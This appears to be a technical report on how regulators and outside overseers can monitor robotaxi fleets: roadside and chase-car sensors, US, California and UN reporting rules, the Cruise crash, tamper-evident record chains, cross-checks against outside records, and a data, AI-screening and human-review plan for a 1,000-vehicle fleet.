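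The samples were small, with only seven of those gaps at traffic lights, and the cause remains uncertain. The public clips date from before 2021 and come from several cities, so the cars' software and surroundings had changed. Waymo also smooths the tracks by using later frames to correct earlier ones, which can hide sudden braking. Human drivers in the dataset also left longer gaps than those in an older study using traffic cameras (2.9 seconds for the second car in a queue, compared with 2.3). Changes to Waymo's driving software can't explain that difference, but the locations and dates might.

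An overseer who relied on Waymo's dataset could reach too favourable a conclusion about how abruptly robotaxis brake. This doesn't show that Waymo tried to hide anything, since it designed the dataset for testing forecasting models.

### Measuring from another car

A sensor on another car can go where there are no roadside units. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (Cellina, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) used such a sensor to test a production car on a French motorway without help from the car's manufacturer. The car had a driver assistance feature that changes lanes, not an ADS, but the method could also work for robotaxis.

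A UN rule requires the feature to abandon a lane change if a faster car in the next lane is too close behind. With speeds in metres per second, the minimum distance in metres is

d = 0.4Δv + Δv²/6 + v,

where v is the speed of the car changing lanes and Δv is how much faster the other car is going. At 110 kilometres an hour, with the other car going 10 faster, the minimum is 33 metres.

The researchers drove the approaching car themselves and measured its distance from the tested car with a lidar on the approaching car's roof. The lidar's position error had a standard deviation of 0.83 metres. Of 27 attempted lane changes, the tested car completed 18 and abandoned 9. Six of the completed changes began too close to the approaching car, three of them by a margin too large to be due to lidar error.

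I would treat those three cases with a little more caution, because staff recorded when the car crossed the lane line only to the nearest second. At a speed difference of 10 kilometres an hour, the distance changes by 2.8 metres each second. The staff didn't consider any of the manoeuvres dangerous. Still, the official approval test requires only one such abandoned lane change, at below 100 kilometres an hour, while these tests took place at 100 to 130, so they revealed behaviour that the approval test doesn't cover.

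An overseer could book robotaxi rides and have an instrumented car follow at a normal distance. It could also use other robotaxis' recordings of the traffic around them. A car from the same fleet can document another's movements, but it may miss the same pedestrians because it runs the same software. A rival company's car runs different software, but the rival has a commercial interest in what it reports.

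### Checking perception and finding causes

Outside sensors can check perception as well as driving if the overseer also has the vehicle's object lists. In the earlier example of 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day, there are 1,000 people on the crossings and the ADS misses 20 of them. If 3% of the crossings have roadside sensors, about 0.6 of the missed people will be at those crossings on an average day. A sensor system that detects 80% of pedestrians would find one of these misses roughly every two days.

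If the same system wrongly reported a person at 1% of the empty crossings, reviewers would also have about 30 false alarms a day, which is only ten minutes of footage at 20 seconds each. But the clocks have to agree closely, because an error of a tenth of a second shifts the recorded position of a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second by a metre.

Without data from the vehicle, an outside sensor can show that a car drove too close to a cyclist, but not which part of the ADS went wrong. The bus cameras in Austin recorded illegal passes but not the remote assistant's wrong answer in January. *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) lists how much access to the ADS's data each safety measure requires.

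Roadside sensors can also fail. Lidar on a traffic signal may lose power when the signal does, so it would need a battery to record the stalled cars in a blackout like San Francisco's.

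## Getting records from the operator and checking them

An overseer needs the operator's records to find out why a vehicle behaved as a roadside camera shows. Some laws require companies to report certain events by a deadline, and others let officials demand records about an event. Officials can only demand records about events they have heard of, so the usefulness of that power depends largely on the reporting requirements.

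### Federal crash reports in the United States

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, which binds 106 named companies, including makers of driver assistance systems. The agency issued the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. It took effect on 16 June and lasts three years from the date of issue. It covers crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must report a crash even if the system switched off a moment earlier.

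| What happened | Deadline for an ADS crash |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days |
| Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, or with less if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a reported crash | 15th of the following month |

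The deadlines start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story, an insurance claim or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

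Five days is soon enough to open an investigation, but the reference fleet's vehicles overwrite their raw data in less than three hours. The report therefore helps an investigator only if the vehicle has already protected the recording.

The order covers only crashes, so a company need not report a car that illegally passes a school bus or stalls in front of a fire engine if no crash results. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA told developers it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The agency probably learned of most of these cases through means other than reports under the order.

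In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses, total mileage or independent verification to the order. It regards the order as an early warning of possible defects rather than a means of comparing companies. It also argues that verification would delay the reports and that it can request mileage during an investigation. The need for speed justifies a short first report but not the omission of mileage, which companies could send separately once a quarter.

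The 2025 version also dropped the requirement to file a report in months without a crash. This saves paperwork, but if a company files nothing, the agency can't tell from that alone whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. Send-on-change reporting without a heartbeat has the same problem. *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, a statement by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, says the new version does not meaningfully address underreporting.

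An overseer who relies on these reports should also confirm that the order has current approval from the Office of Management and Budget. US agencies need that approval to collect information like this, and nobody has to answer a request without a valid approval number. The office last approved the order in March 2023, for three years, and NHTSA announced in May 2026 that it was applying to have the approval reinstated. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

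### What California requires of deployed vehicles

If NHTSA withdraws the federal order, companies must still send California the same crash reports under the June 2025 requirements. They must also tell the state when they have had no collisions.

California DMV made monthly reports from test fleets mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect. The first quarterly reports from fleets in commercial service cover July to September 2026. The main duties for a deployed driverless fleet are:

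| Record | When the state gets it |
|---|---|
| Full federal crash report | By the federal deadlines |
| Mileage and immobilised vehicles | At the end of each quarter |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours of the company receiving it, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | On request; the company keeps them for three years |
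| Answers to other requests for information | Within a "reasonable time", or sooner if there may be an imminent hazard |

For each immobilised robotaxi, the operator must report the time, the vehicle's identification number, how long it was stopped, how it was finally moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The report also gives the car's position to four decimal places, which is accurate to within about 11 metres. All this fits in a few hundred bytes, but the department may not learn of a car that stalled on 1 July until 30 September. By then, a vehicle in the reference fleet would have overwritten even its compressed recordings, which it keeps for 18 days.

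The quarterly reports on system failures cover cases in which a person in the driver's seat took over from a level 3 system, so they leave out robotaxis, which have no such person. If a robotaxi's computer overheats and the car pulls into a parking space, the failure doesn't count as an immobilisation either, because the car did not stop in a travel lane, and the state may never learn of it.

The operator has room to store three years of crash data. Thirty seconds of raw data from a vehicle in the reference fleet take up 30 GB. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate in the independent study of Waymo's cars, the fleet would have about 89 crashes a year. Three years of these 30-second recordings would take up 8 TB, less than one vehicle's ring buffer holds, so the operator could easily keep the minutes after each crash as well.

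A police officer who stops a robotaxi leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company must forward it to the department. An officer who does not stop the car sends copies to both the company and the department, so the department can check whether the company forwards its own copy. To make the same check for traffic stops, the department would need records from the police.

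The California DMV can also ask a company to identify every incident of a given type and to include the video and software versions. One known case of a vehicle passing a school bus could lead to a search of the whole fleet's records. But the operator does the searching, so an official should ask which search terms and time periods it used.

Before 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also cut a fleet's size, hours or area, and it can suspend a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information.

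Federal policy may narrow these state powers. NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace the "patchwork" of state laws. According to Mondaq, the transportation secretary asked Congress in July 2026 for national data sharing and a pilot programme that would override those laws. Federal permissions could become another source of records. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes an exemption from vehicle standards that lets Zoox deploy its robotaxis commercially. The exemption's conditions let NHTSA issue operating authorisations and update them as the technology matures, and the agency could perhaps use those authorisations to require data that the general order does not.

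### The UN rules and other countries

The two new UN texts on automated driving do not yet bind deployed vehicles by themselves. The UN forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. Another law firm, Sidley (2026), explains that each country must then put the regulation into effect through its own rule-making.

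Countries have six months from the United Nations notice of 30 July to object to UN Regulation 185, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to do so about a month after the June vote. A country can still give notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation.

Both texts require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report on them. These duties matter more than in older vehicle rules because the new texts have few fixed pass-or-fail tests. According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service reporting. Draft guidance from May 2026 describes which occurrences to report and provides templates and thresholds, but adds no obligations.

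A country that accepts another country's approval may have less access to records. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to the country accepting the approval, the British representative said it applied only to the authority that granted it. An overseer should find out which authority can demand records and agree in advance how that authority will share them.

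The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to report safety-related occurrences in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold required information. A Chinese representative told the UN working group that China's regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

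Some Chinese cities also require vehicles to send their status to a government platform in real time. Such a feed needs little bandwidth. If each vehicle in the reference fleet sent 100 bytes a second with its position, speed and driving mode, the fleet would need 0.8 Mbps. The government would have its own copy before anyone knew which moments would matter, and the operator could not change or delete that copy afterwards. But the government would still rely on data produced by the vehicle, and the feed would record every passenger trip.

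### What bandwidth does not explain

The size of a record has little to do with whether outsiders can see it.

| Record | Approximate size | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Daily count of help requests from one vehicle | 100 bytes | Companies refuse to disclose it |
| Software version and written account of a crash | A few kilobytes | Companies may claim confidentiality |
| Compressed 20-second clip | 250 MB | Privacy, and reviewers' time |
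| Raw data from a 12-hour day | 43 TB | Bandwidth and storage |

All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles need help, even though the daily counts for the whole reference fleet would take up only 100 kilobytes. One vehicle could upload that in a hundredth of a second. The office considers Tesla's refusal especially concerning because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely.

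May Mobility's objection that the figures are not comparable has some merit. Suppose one company's vehicles send 50 requests per 1,000 miles, but the software resolves 45 of them before anyone answers. Another company's vehicles send 10 requests over the same distance, and people answer them all. The first company looks five times as dependent on its staff as the second if the regulator counts requests, but half as dependent if it counts answers. A regulator could ask for both numbers, and for the number of vehicles that waited in a traffic lane.

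Waymo's claim of commercial confidentiality is also understandable, because a competitor could use the figures to estimate the company's staffing costs or find out where its software performs poorly. California DMV rules already require companies to mark and justify the parts of a submission they consider confidential and to supply a redacted version, which the state may have to disclose.

The federal crash-reporting order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the ADS, whether the vehicle was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees this information in any case and may reject a claim, but a researcher who has only the public file may be unable to tell whether a run of similar crashes began with a software update. Federal law also prevents NHTSA from passing confidential information to state governments.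 California avoids this limit by requiring the full reports directly from the companies.

### The privacy case for sending less

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold images than counts. A robotaxi's cameras film people outside clinics, schools and homes, and its trip records show where passengers go. Even the modest random audit described earlier would give reviewers 2,160 street clips a day. The people in them have not agreed to take part, and many will not know that a car filmed them.

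The California DMV requires companies either to tell passengers what personal information they collect beyond what they need to operate the vehicle safely, or to anonymise that information. The state's definition of personal information covers only information linked to passengers, owners and lessees, so the rule does not protect pedestrians whom the car films.

Removing detail to protect privacy can make records harder to check. Manufacturers of privately owned vehicles can leave the time, place and identification number out of their immobilisation reports. This keeps an owner's movements private, but it also prevents anyone from matching a report to an emergency call. A regulator could instead receive the exact details in confidence and publish coordinates to two decimal places, which gives a vehicle's position only to within about a kilometre.

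An operator could blur faces and number plates in images before routine review and keep the originals under restricted access. Reviewers would sometimes need the originals, for example to see whether a pedestrian was looking at the car or a police officer was waving it on. Setting a deletion date and logging everyone who opens a file would reduce the risk of misuse. These protections are unnecessary for a fleet's monthly total of help requests because it identifies nobody.

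### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

An early video clip showed the impact but ended before the dragging, which appeared in a longer recording. Cruise had the longer version when it met officials the next day, but what they saw was later disputed. The state motor vehicle department said the footage it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had moved again. The California State Assembly paper refers to claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging.

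Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. The law firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they had meant the video to show it.

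Officials may have missed part of the video because of the poor connection, but Cruise could still have told them about the dragging in one spoken sentence and sent the file for them to watch later. The state withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without a driver, and the company never regained it. In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

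After a serious crash, an overseer should therefore ask for the video file rather than watch it in a meeting, and require a written account of every movement the vehicle made after first contact. The recording should continue until the vehicle's final stop. Even a short log of wheel speed would have shown at once that the clip ended too early.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Sequence numbers are the simplest check on a set of records. If a vehicle numbers its events from 1 to 200 and the operator hands over 197 of them, the overseer can ask about the missing three. A failed disc may have destroyed them, but the operator has to explain the gap.

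An operator could still renumber the records, so the vehicle should also link them with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The hash of each record includes the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone changes or deletes record 50, every later hash changes too. The vehicle signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends it to the overseer at the end of each day. A hash usually takes up 32 bytes, so the whole reference fleet would send 32 kilobytes a day, plus the signatures.

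When the operator later hands over the records, the overseer recalculates the hashes. If the last one matches the hash the vehicle sent, nobody has changed or removed a record since then. This doesn't prove that the records were originally accurate or complete. If the ADS missed a pedestrian, the vehicle will sign an object list that omits the pedestrian. An operator that controls the key and the software could also produce false records before the daily hash goes out, so someone independent should inspect both. NHTSA considered a requirement for cryptographic ledgers to be outside the scope of its crash reporting order, but a permit or a contract could include one.

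#### Comparing mileage with the number of reports

Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. The California State Assembly paper reports that automated vehicle companies told NHTSA of 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, while the agency's estimate of future paperwork is about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. Without the mileage for each figure, an outsider cannot tell how much of the difference growing fleets would explain.

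An overseer that knows a fleet's mileage can notice when the operator reports far fewer crashes than expected. The reference fleet drives about 17.3 million miles a quarter, so at 1.28 crashes per million miles it should have about 22 crashes. If crashes occur independently at that rate, the chance of 10 or fewer is about 0.35%. An operator that reports 10 has become safer, moved to easier roads or failed to report some crashes, and the overseer has good reason to find out which. But if the operator hid only 2 of 22 crashes, the remaining 20 would look like ordinary variation. The overseer also has to check the mileage, for example against odometer readings, because an operator that understates both mileage and crashes will appear to have a normal crash rate.

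#### Comparing reports with outside records

Outside records can reveal individual omissions. Suppose an operator reports 40 immobilised vehicles in a quarter. Emergency call records contain 25 cases that meet the same definition, and 20 of these are also in the operator's reports. The operator has therefore reported 80% of the cases in the emergency records. If it reported the same share of all cases, the total is

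N ≈ 40 × 25 / 20 = 50.

Ten cases are then missing from the operator's reports. The emergency records contain five of them, and the other five are in neither set. With so few cases, the 95% range for the share of cases the operator reported is 59% to 93%, which puts the total between 43 and 67.

This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that a case's presence in one set doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. That is unlikely here. A car that blocks a main road for an hour will probably prompt both an emergency call and a careful company report, while a short stop on a quiet street may prompt neither. The estimate of 50 would then be too low. San Francisco's transportation authority warned in 2023 that the stops it knew about were probably a fraction of the total, according to the California State Assembly paper. Most of the reports were from late at night, when few people were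 around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stopped car.

An operator's reports and 911 records also have to cover the same kinds of events to be comparable. If a car blocks a junction and then drives away, someone may call 911, but the operator is right to leave the stop out of its immobilisation report.

| Outside record | What an unmatched case can prove | What the record misses |
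|---|---|---|
| Police notice | The company did not report a violation that an officer alleged | Violations that no officer saw |
| Emergency call | The company left out a stop, if the stop meets the legal definition | Stops that nobody called about |
| Insurance claim | The company knew of an alleged crash and did not report it | Damage for which nobody claimed |
| Public video | At least one event is missing from the reports | Everything nobody filmed or posted |

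Insurance claims are particularly useful for checking federal crash reports because a claim counts as notice of the crash. If a company received a claim for a reportable crash and filed no report, the overseer can show that it broke the federal reporting order without proving who caused the crash. But the California DMV allows companies to insure themselves, in which case the operator may hold the claim file. The overseer would then need records from the other driver's insurer, and a pedestrian or cyclist may not have an insurer.

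A public video needs more checking, since someone may have edited it or given the wrong date. The overseer can compare its time and place with the position log that the vehicle signed that day. If the log shows the car was there, the operator has to produce its own recording or explain why it no longer has one.

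## A monitoring plan for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles

A plan for the reference fleet needs triggers, random clips and object lists, because each misses failures that the others can reveal. The plan has to divide limited mobile data and reviewer time among the three. In the plan below, the operator's vehicles collect the data, while the external overseer chooses the random clips and gets its own copy of every alert, object list and clip.

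### Dividing 10 GB a day

Suppose each vehicle can upload 10 GB a day over the mobile network. Uploading that much takes 17 minutes at 80 Mbps and a little over two hours at 10 Mbps, so even a slow connection is enough. Each clip is 80 MB and contains 20 seconds of video from four cameras, compressed to 8 Mbps per camera, with no lidar data.

| Upload | Per vehicle per day | Mobile data | Footage from the whole fleet |
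|---|---|---|---|
| Object lists | 12 hours | 2.16 GB | None |
| Triggered clips | 20 | 1.60 GB | 111 hours |
| Random clips | 30 | 2.40 GB | 167 hours |
| Requests | Up to 48 clips | 3.84 GB | Up to 267 hours |

Status messages of 100 bytes every ten seconds add less than half a megabyte. The vehicle should send these and any alerts first. If it can't upload all its random clips during the day, it should keep the rest and upload them at the depot.

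The raw version of each clip is 20 GB and can only be copied at the depot. Six times a day, before the vehicle overwrites its raw data, the overseer's computer picks five random moments from the previous two hours of driving and tells the vehicle to protect the raw clips of them. The raw versions of all 50 triggered and random clips take up 1 TB per vehicle, which the depot link can copy in 13 minutes. Copying them all would give the operator a petabyte to store from the fleet every night, so the operator should copy only the raw clips that reviewers need. If reviewers take a day to choose, each vehicle has to hold two days of raw clips, which take up a fifth of its ring buffer.

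Reviewing the clips is harder than uploading them. The random and triggered clips together add up to 278 hours of footage a day. If one person can watch six hours of footage in a shift, the operator needs about 46 reviewers on duty every day, not counting the time they spend replaying clips and writing notes.

### What AI models miss

AI models could screen all 50,000 clips, but general-purpose models miss many events. Trinci, Piñeiro Monteagudo and Taccari (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal Large Language Models for Safety-Critical Driving Video Analysis*, tested seven general-purpose models on dashcam clips from Verizon Connect, a fleet-tracking company. Given both video and motion-sensor data, the models caught between 25% and 69% of the collisions and near-collisions. A small model the researchers trained for the task caught 87%, and 93% of its alarms were correct. Without the motion data,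 its overall accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, so vehicles should send speed and acceleration with every clip.

The 93% figure would be far lower on random clips, because about half of the test clips contained an event. The published results imply that the trained model raised a false alarm on about 7% of normal clips. The test also used only the part of each video around the strongest braking or acceleration, so it doesn't show that the model can find a traffic violation that involves neither.

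The frame rate matters too. When Bhat and colleagues trained their NVIDIA model on video with 30 frames a second, it classified 76% of clips correctly, compared with 66% at 15 frames a second and 41% at one. Collisions and near-collisions are often visible for less than half a second, so an operator that drops frames to reduce the amount of data may drop the ones that show the event.

Models that warn of danger before an accident have more trouble with false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one false alarm on 82% of normal driving clips. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) reports that its model's performance dropped substantially when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of normal clips. Reviewing a finished clip should be easier than predicting an accident, because the clip shows how the scene ends.

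Cost also limits the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that monitoring one camera all day would cost up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, but $49 to $109 with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The fleet's random clips contain about 28 camera-days of video, so screening them would cost up to roughly $330,000 a day with Opus 4.7 and roughly $1,400 to $3,000 with the open-weight models. The open-weight models were much too slow for live warnings, but a reviewer can wait until the next day for the results.

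Detecting a traffic violation requires several correct judgements in a row. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalist Meets Specialists* that a model checking for a red-light violation has to find the right vehicle, signal and stop line, then track the vehicle and compare the timing, and an error in any step can change the answer. On multiple-choice questions about roadside video, GPT-5.5 scored 65%, and the best of the four largest models they tested scored 70%.

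People still do better than models on some visual tasks. In *MotoVerse* (2026), people correctly identified the manoeuvres of motorcycles and other motorised two-wheelers in 79% of 50 clips, compared with 54% for the best model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested tasks unrelated to driving, in which viewers have to scan an image piece by piece, for example to count connected shapes. People solved 96% of them, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5, the best model tested. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, so an operator should test the model it plans to use on its own clips.

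An overseer can reduce the work by searching video in two stages. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 96 hours of video from fixed cameras at junctions in Bellevue and New York. A quick scan looks for road users who come close to each other or whose paths cross. A slower check then confirms or rejects each case and records the reason. The system inspected 9% of the Bellevue video and 12% of the New York video. It scored 0.84 and 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A method that analysed every movement in all the video scored 0.74 and 0.71.

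In the main test, every search was for a conflict that the footage contained, so the results don't show how the system handles video without one. The researchers also count an encounter as a conflict only if someone visibly reacts, for example by braking or swerving. If a robotaxi drives past a pedestrian it hasn't detected and the pedestrian doesn't react either, the system could reject the case.

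### What people miss

Human reviewers miss more events when events are rare. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and reported any hazard that required an immediate response. For the most dangerous quarter of hazards, the miss rate was at least twice as high when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. Telling participants about the effect beforehand did not reduce it. Letting them correct their answers helped most with the most dangerous hazards, so reviewers should be able to replay a clip and change their answer.

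*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same problem in airport baggage screening, where people look at fewer objects per image when threats are rare. Reviewers of 20-second clips have much more time than the drivers in the experiments, but the events they look for will usually be rarer than 4%.

Reviewers also disagree more about some questions than others. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people nearly always agreed on whether there was a stop sign (kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less about visibility at junctions (0.33). A review form should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the car crossed the stop line before stopping, rather than whether it drove safely.

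People who judge an event from an object list should also see the video. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated automatic braking events from overhead replays that showed objects as boxes, without camera images. All three agreed in just over two thirds of cases, and the paper suggests that the missing visual context explains some of the disagreement.

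### Choosing what people check

Suppose one random clip in 1,000, or 30 a day, contains a collision or near-collision. A screening model as good as the one Trinci and colleagues trained would flag 26 of these and about 2,100 normal clips. Reviewers could watch the flagged clips in 12 hours. The same number of clips chosen at random would include only about two of the 30 events.

Reviewers also need to watch some clips that the model didn't flag, or nobody will know what it misses. If they watch 2,160 of these a day, chosen at random, they should find about nine missed events in a month. The recall calculation used for triggers then gives an estimated recall of 87%, with a 95% range of 78% to 94%. Flagged and unflagged clips should be mixed in one queue, so that reviewers don't know which ones the model flagged.

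Of the 20,000 triggered clips, reviewers should check every suspected collision, every case in which a remote assistant told the ADS that a suspected hazard was absent, and a random share of the rest. If that makes 2,000 clips, the total to review is about 6,300 clips a day, or 35 hours of footage. Six reviewers could watch that in a day, but twelve would be needed if reviewing each clip takes twice its running time. Raw versions of these clips would take up 126 TB a day instead of a petabyte.

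The results should go into a fixed form so that the operator can count them. In the roadside system that Shang and Li describe, reviewers keep or reject each candidate event and record the main type of error, such as a broken track. The researchers use these records to correct the tracks and improve the screening rules. An operator that does the same should measure the model's recall again after each change.

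To find pedestrians the vehicle missed, software compares the vehicle's object list with the results of a second detection model. Reviewers then check the disagreements, which adds to their workload. Running the second model on all 167 hours of random clips would cost about $1,900 a day at the processor price given in the section on edge computing.

### Four failures

**A collision** is the easiest of the four to notice. The vehicle sends an alert within seconds, and the clip takes 8 seconds to upload at 80 Mbps or about a minute at 10 Mbps. A light impact with a pedestrian may not set off a braking trigger, so the vehicle also needs to save a clip whenever a detected object comes within touching distance. If the ADS never detected the person, the overseer may have to rely on a report from someone at the scene.

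A vehicle that commits a traffic violation while driving smoothly, such as passing a stopped school bus, may not set off any trigger. Reviewers could find the violation the next day by searching for clips near school bus stops, but only if someone has thought to look for it. The random clips cover 1.4% of all driving. If some other violation happens once in 10,000 hours, they will include one about every 60 days, and a model or a reviewer still has to recognise it.

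Complaints can be faster. When NHTSA opened an investigation into possible traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system rather than an ADS, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might be relevant. A robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to complain, so the operator needs to give other road users an easy way to report problems.

**An undetected pedestrian whom the vehicle doesn't hit** doesn't appear in the object list. In the earlier example with 20 such cases a day, the random clips would contain one about every four days. If the second model detects half of the cases in those clips, reviewers would find about one a week on average.

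Status messages can reveal **many vehicles stopping at once** without video. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. During the San Francisco blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

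An alarm could go off when 20 vehicles have been stopped in traffic lanes for two minutes, or when 20 stop sending status messages within a minute of each other. The second rule covers failures that cut off status messages as well as stopping the vehicles. The city's emergency centre should receive the alarm at the same time as the operator. Vehicles should wait to send video until the alarm is over, since hundreds of clips would use bandwidth needed for urgent messages.

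Status messages should also include battery charge. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. An overseer who had the battery levels could have predicted this.

| Failure | What reveals it | How soon | Who learns of it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Alert and triggered clip | Seconds to a minute or so | Operator, and the overseer if it gets a copy |
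| Smooth violation near a bus stop | Search by place and time | The next day | Reviewers |
| Other smooth violation, once in 10,000 hours | Random clips | About two months, if reviewers recognise it | Reviewers |
| The same violations | Complaints and outside cameras | Minutes to weeks | Police, school district or regulator |
| Undetected pedestrian | Second model on random clips | About a week | Whoever runs the second model |
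| Many vehicles stopping | Status messages, or sudden silence | One to two minutes | Operator, and the city if it gets a copy |

Unless the operator agrees to share the data, an outside overseer would see little of this beyond the crashes the operator has to report.

### Testing the system before relying on it

The delays and detection rates in this plan are assumptions until someone tests them. Testers can start by **planting events** whose details they know and the reviewers don't. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For a robotaxi fleet, testers can put old clips of known violations into the review queue. If reviewers find all 59 planted clips, their recall for similar clips is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If they find 90 of 100, their recall is between 82% and 95%, at the same confidence level. The planted clips should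 include difficult cases, such as a cyclist at night, and analysts must remove all planted clips before calculating event rates.

Planted clips test only the review. Engineers can test the triggers and the upload by playing the motion data from a real crash into the trigger software of a parked vehicle. They can test the check for undetected pedestrians by deleting a pedestrian from the copy of the object list that the vehicle sends, without changing the list it uses to drive. The second model should then report a disagreement.

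For a **simulated loss of connection**, testers disconnect a parked vehicle's modem for ten minutes and trigger several events. The operator's staff should get an alarm after the agreed number of missed messages, and every event should arrive once the connection returns, with no gaps in the event numbers. Testers should also slow the connection to 0.5 Mbps, as in the crowded stadium. At that speed, an 80 MB clip takes 21 minutes to upload, which gives them time to check that a new crash alert interrupts it. Finally, they should disconnect several hundred vehicles at once, because a system that handles one lost vehicle may still fail when a whole district loses its connection.

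A **replay of known incidents** shows whether the current system would have detected them. The operator can run its triggers on recordings of the school bus passings in Austin, and send its control centre simulated requests at the rate seen in the San Francisco blackout. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail, argues that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. A replay with more vehicles, a failed mobile network and blocked roads could provide part of that proof.

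In all these tests, the operator should report recall and delay together, as the share of all planted events that reached a reviewer within a set time, such as one minute for a crash and one day for a traffic violation. Average delay is a worse measure because it leaves out events that never arrive. The overseer should choose the events and the timing, and repeat a few tests without notice after every major software update.

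### Signs that the plan is failing

If the number of events falls just after a trigger changes, the change itself may be the cause. Suppose hard-braking events fall by 40% in the week after the operator raises the threshold. The operator can check whether the cars are braking hard less often by running the old and new rules side by side for two weeks. If the old rule still produces as many events as before, only the counting has changed. A new screening model or prompt can also lower the count without any change in driving. In *Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), more detailed prompts raised the precision of Gemini 1.5, an older model, to 90%, but its recall fell.

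Counts that are too regular are also suspicious. If a vehicle uploads exactly 20 triggered clips every day, it has probably reached its limit and is discarding others. If a vehicle that averages 20 clips a day sends none, a broken sensor or modem is much more likely than a day without events, which has a chance of about two in a billion if the events are independent.

Late reports can reveal a fault further along the reporting chain. Carrier Management (August 2025) reported that NHTSA was examining why Tesla had submitted crash reports late, many of them in a single batch. Tesla attributed the timing to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to the company, notes that some crashes had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them, and that communication problems with parts on the vehicles may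 have contributed to the delays.

Other operators can use the letter's questions as a checklist. NHTSA asked how Tesla learns of service disruptions, when outages had affected its reporting, and what it had changed in the software that finds reportable crashes. It also asked what Tesla does when a complaint describes a crash that its own data don't confirm. If a fault kept the crash out of those data, a company that trusted them alone could wrongly dismiss the complaint.

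An overseer should track the share of events that outsiders report before the monitoring system does. If that share rises, or if reviewers start missing more of the planted clips, the plan is working less well, even if fewer events are recorded.
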